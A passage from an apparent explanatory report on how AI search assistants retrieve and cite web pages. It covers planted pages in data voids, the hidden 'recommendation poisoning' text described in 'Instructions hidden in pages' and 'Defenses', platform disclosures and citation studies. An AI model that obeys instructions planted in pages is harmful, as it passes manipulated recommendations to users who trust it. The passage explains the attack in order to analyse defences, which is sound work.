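Propaganda campaigns try something similar on a larger scale. They publish the same false stories on many websites, hoping that AI systems will pick them up. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* mentions reports of such campaigns. Chatbots handled false stories of this kind fairly well in the more recent NPR and NewsGuard test, but that test didn't include self-promotional rankings like Germain's, so it didn't retest his result.

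### Why obscure subjects are easier to manipulate

The false story about the monastery in Kyiv competes with many news reports about who shelled it. An assistant that retrieves twenty pages will probably find several that contradict the story, and the model may also have learned the facts in training. By contrast, hardly anyone had written about hot-dog-eating journalists before Germain did. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the topic was easy to dominate because there was essentially no search interest in it, according to Google's data.

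On such a subject, a planted page may be the closest match to the query because nothing else matches. The model then has no other page to compare it with and little relevant information from its training. Researchers call these gaps data voids. Chen and Koudas have some indirect evidence that a single page matters more in data voids. As described earlier, a cited page from an outside source did far more to get a little-known software vendor named than to get a large internet provider named. Those pages were ordinary sources, but a planted page could have the same effect.

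Independent heat-pump tests are also fairly scarce, especially for a new model or an uncommon temperature. A seller could set up a website that looks like a test institute's and publish a flattering report. If no real laboratory has tested the model, the fake report may be the only page that seems to answer the request. Asking the assistant for a second source would help only if that source had done its own tests, since other websites may repeat the first report.

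### Instructions hidden in pages

A web page can also contain text addressed to the model instead of the reader, such as an instruction to recommend a certain product or leave out a competitor. This is called prompt injection. It can work because the page's text enters the same context window as the user's request, and the model has to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only process. *Google updates its spam rules to include attempts to ‘manipulate’ AI* (Bonifield, 2026) describes a version of this called "recommendation poisoning".

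A reader may have no way to notice the instruction, because it can be in a part of the page that browsers don't display. The link in the answer would work, and the visible text might even support what the assistant wrote, but the reader can't see that the page also influenced which products the assistant chose.

Injected instructions can do more damage when an assistant has access to private information or can take actions. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what the model can do even if it follows them. Anthropic, for example, restricts which web addresses Claude can open. A page can still influence a recommendation despite this restriction, because that requires no further action by the model.

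### Defenses

Planted recommendations are hard to filter out because they look like ordinary ones. According to *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* (2026), by the marketing agency Truelogic, researchers at Cornell Tech got their recommendations into 38 to 51 percent of sessions with AI research agents by planting 13 words of text. They found no way to defend reliably against this without making the results worse for users.

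*SourceBench* recommends that AI search systems give explicit weight to the credibility of a source, which would have made Germain's personal website less influential. But in a search about heat pumps, the same weighting could exclude a small laboratory with the only real test at −25 °C. Requiring several sources for every recommendation would cause a similar problem, because a good test may be the only one of its kind.

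Google also relies on penalties. On May 15, 2026, it clarified that its spam policies cover generative AI responses, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Websites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google told reporters the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek. It began rolling out an update to its spam systems on June 24, but neither the policy nor the update shows how many planted recommendations Google catches.

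The policy also covers hidden text meant to manipulate search engines, and large numbers of pages made mainly to influence rankings. Google's guide for site owners applies the second rule to GEO, so a company breaks the policy if it writes a separate page for every query an assistant might send, mainly to influence rankings or AI answers. This limits how far publishers can act on the finding that pages matching people's questions get more citations. One clear page about heat pumps at −20 °C is fine, but a hundred nearly identical pages for different temperatures and towns would probably count as spam.

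Google can enforce these rules only in its own results. A page it removes may still be in another assistant's index, and its policy doesn't bind OpenAI or Perplexity. For a recommendation that matters, the user should check who published the page and whether the publisher is also at the top of the list.

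## What users and outside researchers can see

Users can open a cited page to see who published it. They would need a record of the search to find out which other pages the assistant found and why it left them out. Developers can get part of that record through the APIs, but the consumer apps show much less.

### What the products disclose

The table shows what ChatGPT users and developers using three APIs can learn about a single answer. It is based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides from November 2026, Google's from June, and OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT users from August.

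| Information | ChatGPT app | OpenAI's API | Claude's API | Gemini's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries sent | Not listed | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Pages retrieved | Cited pages and some other links | Full list on request | Addresses and titles, with encrypted text | Only the sources used |
| Pages opened | Not listed | Yes, for reasoning models | Calls to the separate fetch tool | Not listed |
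| Ranking | Not given | Order of the list, unexplained | Order of the list, unexplained | Not given |
| Reasons for citing a page | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI's API gives the fullest record, but developers must request the list of retrieved pages. Even researchers can miss this option. For example, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) write in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* that the API returns only the sources in the response itself. The list also includes live sports, weather and finance feeds under labels such as "oai-weather", which may leave a reader with no page to check.

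The list of queries shows what Gemini searched for, and Google's guide describes it as useful for understanding Gemini's reasoning. But without a list of rejected pages, a researcher who notices that a heat-pump report is missing can't tell whether Gemini never found it or found it and left it out.

When Claude filters search results with a program, Anthropic's API response includes the search calls and raw results that the program used. Developers can choose to leave these out, which spares them a lot of text they may not need, and the answer still has citations. But a company that leaves them out may be unable to tell its users later which pages Claude rejected.

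Google's results page shows the links in an AI Overview and the ordinary results beneath it, but not the fan-out queries. Perplexity shows a fixed number of source cards, according to *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026). For that study, seven people asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews mental health questions in June and July 2026 and copied down every link. In English, the typical answer from each product had 10 to 12 citations, but a few ChatGPT answers had far more, which raised ChatGPT's average to 32.

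Users of other languages sometimes saw no sources. ChatGPT gave none in 33 percent of its answers in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, and 23 percent of those in Japanese. AI Overviews gave none in 30 percent of its answers in Hindi.

None of these products shows why it cited a page. One answer about anxiety medication came with a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic and one to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the system was matching similar words. That seems likely, but the user sees only the link. Asking the assistant wouldn't confirm this, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

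### What ChatGPT sends to the browser

The ChatGPT app receives more information than it displays. While ChatGPT writes an answer, OpenAI's servers stream data to the user's browser. Between late March and late July 2026, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues extracted the queries and the retrieved pages from this stream for four versions of ChatGPT (*Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, 2026).

The researchers found that when someone asked a question in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English about 70 percent of the time. A user who knew this could ask for a search in Chinese as well. GPT-5.4 Thinking sent an average of 11.8 queries per answer, in about three rounds. In later rounds it often restricted a query to one website, so a laboratory outside the chosen sites could not have appeared.

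The stream isn't a complete record either. The queries were missing from 261 of the 1,600 answers by GPT-5.3 Instant, and companies can change what they send at any time. Until July 2026, each web result in the stream was labeled with the search system that supplied it. In a test that Search Engine Land describes, 88.1 percent of 9,946 searches came mainly from a source labeled Labrador, 9.9 percent from Bright, 1.7 percent from Oxylabs and 0.3 percent from SERP. When a repeated prompt got its results from a different source, the overlap in pages fell from 27 to 15 percent. Users had no way to know that a change of source was one reason their links had changed.

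Resoneo (2026) used the labels to test whether ChatGPT gets results from Google. It ran the same queries on Google and Bing and looked for the pages that Bright and Oxylabs, two of ChatGPT's four sources, had supplied. About a third were on Google's first page and a twentieth on Bing's. When a page appeared on Google, its title matched Google's version character for character nine times out of ten, including the dots where Google had shortened it. Another search engine would probably shorten titles differently, so the dots are good evidence that Bright and Oxylabs were copying Google's results. In the test above, the two together supplied the results for about one search in nine.

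The labels disappeared from the stream on July 21 and 22. OpenAI may have removed them to hide its suppliers or as part of routine maintenance. Outsiders now have to infer the source from the form of the results.

### Three ways to study an assistant from outside

Donated conversations, the first of the three main methods, contain what people actually asked and the responses they got. Amani and colleagues used them to count searches and citations on four chatbots. But the records include only what the company chose to save, and researchers can't change one word of a request to test the effect. The web pages may also have changed since the conversation. People with something private in their histories may be less willing to donate them, so health and legal questions could be underrepresented.

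The second method is replay through an API, which lets researchers choose the questions, repeat them and vary one thing at a time. Chen and Koudas used it to learn where ChatGPT's cited pages had ranked. But a replay leaves out the consumer app's instructions, so its results may not match what ChatGPT users see.

The third method is to visit the live product, by hand or with an automated browser, as Xu and colleagues did for AI Overviews. This captures the page as a visitor sees it, but it usually misses personalization because researchers tend to browse without an account or history. It also shows little of what happened before the answer unless researchers can read the browser's data stream.

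Live products can also change during a study. In two of the sessions run by Jiang and colleagues, ChatGPT switched to a different model without notice, after 14 answers in one and 16 in the other. OpenAI retired two of the four versions before the researchers finished with them.

### How well the API represents ChatGPT

Jiang and colleagues tested how closely OpenAI's API matches the ChatGPT app. They took 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, from Search Arena, a public collection of people's conversations with search-equipped models. Within three days, they put each question to the app and the API 20 times each. They also collected five pages of Google results. The table shows how many of the pages and websites that GPT-5.5 Instant cited in any of its 20 app answers to a question also appeared elsewhere.

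| Where the researchers looked | Share of the app's cited pages found | Share of its cited websites found |
|---|---|---|
| Five pages of Google results | 6.4% | 22.8% |
| Pages the API cited | 13.0% | 23.9% |
| All pages the API returned | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| Google and all API pages together | 26.2% | 48.7% |

Even the widest search missed about three quarters of the pages the app cited and half of the websites. The app also cited 23.3 percent of the pages and 40.5 percent of the websites that the API cited. The results for GPT-5.3 Instant were similar, with slightly more pages found in total but fewer of the API's citations matching the app's.

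The study has no baseline to show how much of this gap comes from the API. Of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved for a question, 44.5 percent appeared in only one of 20 runs, so a second batch of 20 answers from the app would also miss many pages from the first. The researchers could estimate this variation from their existing data by comparing ten of the app's answers with the other ten. Their count of cited pages also includes supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a source but doesn't always show to the user.

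Encarnación and colleagues found even less overlap. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias, three times each through the app and three times each through the API. With search on, only 4 percent of all the pages and 7 percent of all the websites cited for a question appeared in both the app's and the API's answers. By the same measure, the GPT-5.3 figures from Jiang and colleagues work out to roughly 8 percent of pages and 15 percent of websites. Their overlap may be higher because 20 attempts give more chances of a match than three.

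The answers were much more alike than the sources. Accuracy in the app and the API differed by two to four percentage points. For one question about harmful language, both gave the same correct answer, but the app cited HelpGuide and Psychology Today while the API cited Netsweeper. The questions were multiple-choice, which few people ask a search assistant, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary requests. Still, API tests probably reflect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers better than they reflect which pages it cites.

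### Other companies' APIs

The size of the gap seems to depend on the company. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their mental health questions through three APIs on July 23, 2026, a few days after finishing with the apps.

| App and API model | Citations per answer, app | Citations per answer, API | Answers without citations, app | Answers without citations, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-5.4 mini | 22.0 | 3.8 | 14.5% | 49.7% |
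| AI Overviews and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.3 | 11.5 | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Perplexity and Sonar | 9.7 | 12.9 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

They also sorted the English citations into nine types, such as government, academic and commercial health websites. The share of each type differed between the app and the API by an average of 1.1 percentage points for Perplexity, 4.0 for Google and 10.6 for OpenAI. Government websites made up 70.6 percent of GPT-5.4 mini's citations and 26.4 percent of ChatGPT's.

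Much of OpenAI's gap may come from the choice of model. The companies don't disclose which models their free apps use, and GPT-5.4 mini was the researchers' best guess at a comparable one. In the API, it searched for only half of the prompts, and adding "List your sources" raised its search rate from 12 to 88 percent. The instruction made little difference in the apps, except that ChatGPT gave about ten more citations per English answer.

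Differences in procedure could also exaggerate the gap. App testers were told to repeat a question up to five times if the answer had no sources, but the researchers didn't repeat API requests. If only the last attempt counted, the apps would seem to omit sources less often than they do.

Perplexity's app and API may cite different pages despite the small gap between them. Two lists can have the same proportion of academic websites without sharing a single article, and the study doesn't report how many pages overlapped. The settings matter too, since every Sonar response in this study had citations, while Perplexity's model rarely cited anything in Chen and Koudas's study. A study that reports results for "Perplexity" therefore also needs to name the model and settings.

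### Whether people open the links

The best evidence on clicks comes from a randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In it, 1,065 people in the United States kept a browser extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 of them, Google looked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95 percent of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

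On searches that would normally produce an Overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, not counting ads, compared with 0.61 times for people who didn't, a 38 percent reduction. The share of searches with no such click rose from 54 percent without the Overview to 72 percent with it. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. A revised version of the study from June 2026 puts the reduction at 39.8 percent, according to PPC Land.

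The reduction in clicks came entirely from searches where the Overview was at the top of the page, which is where it appeared more than 80 percent of the time. When it was further down, removing it had no effect. Google may place Overviews differently for different kinds of questions, so this doesn't prove that moving them down would restore the clicks.

People in the two groups reported equally good search experiences. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visits from publishers without a measurable benefit to users. That is a fair summary of the survey, but a questionnaire given after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. The participants also took paid online surveys and used Chrome on desktop computers, so the effect could differ on phones.

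The 38 percent is a net figure that includes clicks on the Overview's own links. Those links drew only about 8 percent of all clicks, too few to make up for the lost visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that 1 percent of visits to a page with an Overview led to a click on a cited source. Its figures match a Pew Research Center analysis of browsing in March 2025, so they probably describe an older version of the feature.

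Not clicking is often reasonable: someone who only wants to know when a television program starts has little reason to open a source. But when an Overview makes a claim that its sources don't support, few users will find out at these click rates.

Chatbot users don't check much more often. In a user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found the most checking on ChatGPT, where people pointed at references about 22 percent of the time and clicked on them about 12 percent. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. People may say they check more than they do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece about research for a publishers' association, reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British Ipsos survey said they click through to links.

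In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), as reported by The Decoder, 4 percent of people in 27 markets say they always or often click from chatbots to original news sources, compared with 19 percent for search engines. These percentages cover all respondents, far fewer of whom use chatbots than search engines for news, so they understate how often chatbot users click relative to search users. Chatbot users who click are more likely than search users to be verifying something, with 44 percent clicking to check facts and 43 percent to check the source.

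### Links and trust

Links can make an answer more persuasive even if nobody opens them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Perhaps they found that the links were irrelevant, or perhaps people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check.

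The conversations from which Jiang and colleagues drew their questions include about 12,000 votes in which people compared two answers. People tended to prefer the answer with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with these preferences almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.273) as correct ones (0.285). The votes alone can't prove that irrelevant links caused these preferences, because an answer with many links may also be longer or better in other ways. But together with the experiment on random citations, they are a good reason to doubt that users will notice bad sourcing and mark answers down for it.

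A company that trains models on users' preferences should therefore have someone, or another model, open the links before scoring an answer.

### Publisher controls and regulation

Publishers can already block bots or use "nosnippet", and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed giving them more control over whether AI Overviews can use their content. By April 2026, publishers had also complained about Overviews to European antitrust regulators. Agarwal and Sen cite an argument that Google may be using its search monopoly in ways that violate US antitrust law. Their experiment measures lost visits, which may matter in such cases, but they stress that it doesn't establish an antitrust or copyright violation.

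Opting out might not bring back many visits. If one newspaper withdraws its articles, Google can still write an Overview from other websites, so the newspaper loses its link there and still loses most of the clicks. Publishers would benefit more if many of them withdrew together, but each would have a reason to stay in while the others left. Agarwal and Sen add that opting out could affect a publisher's ordinary ranking over time, although nobody yet knows whether it will.

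They suggest making source links much more prominent, or paying publishers. Paying for each citation would be simple to administer, but it wouldn't replace the subscribers and regular readers that a website gains from visits. Licensing deals could also favor large publishers that can negotiate. More prominent links would help readers too, if the linked pages support the text.

### How much companies should disclose

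These proposals would give publishers more control, but they wouldn't show users how an assistant reached its answer. Companies have some good reasons not to show everything. A detailed account of ranking signals would help competitors, as well as people who plant false recommendations.

A full record would also be hard to read. GPT-5.4 Thinking retrieved an average of 74 main pages per answer, and few users would want to look through that many addresses. A panel that stays closed until the user opens it would solve this layout problem.

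The other two reasons apply much more to the ranking formula than to the record of a single search. A list of queries doesn't reveal how the search engine scored the results. Marketers can already get queries from the APIs or the browser's data stream, so leaving queries off the screen mostly hides them from ordinary users. Publishing all the queries in one place could still make it easier to write pages aimed at common ones, which is a reason to show each user only the queries behind their own answer.

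For the heat-pump request, a useful panel would list the queries, the pages found, and the pages the assistant opened. OpenAI's API already gives developers most of this for reasoning models, so ChatGPT could show it without revealing anything about the ranking.
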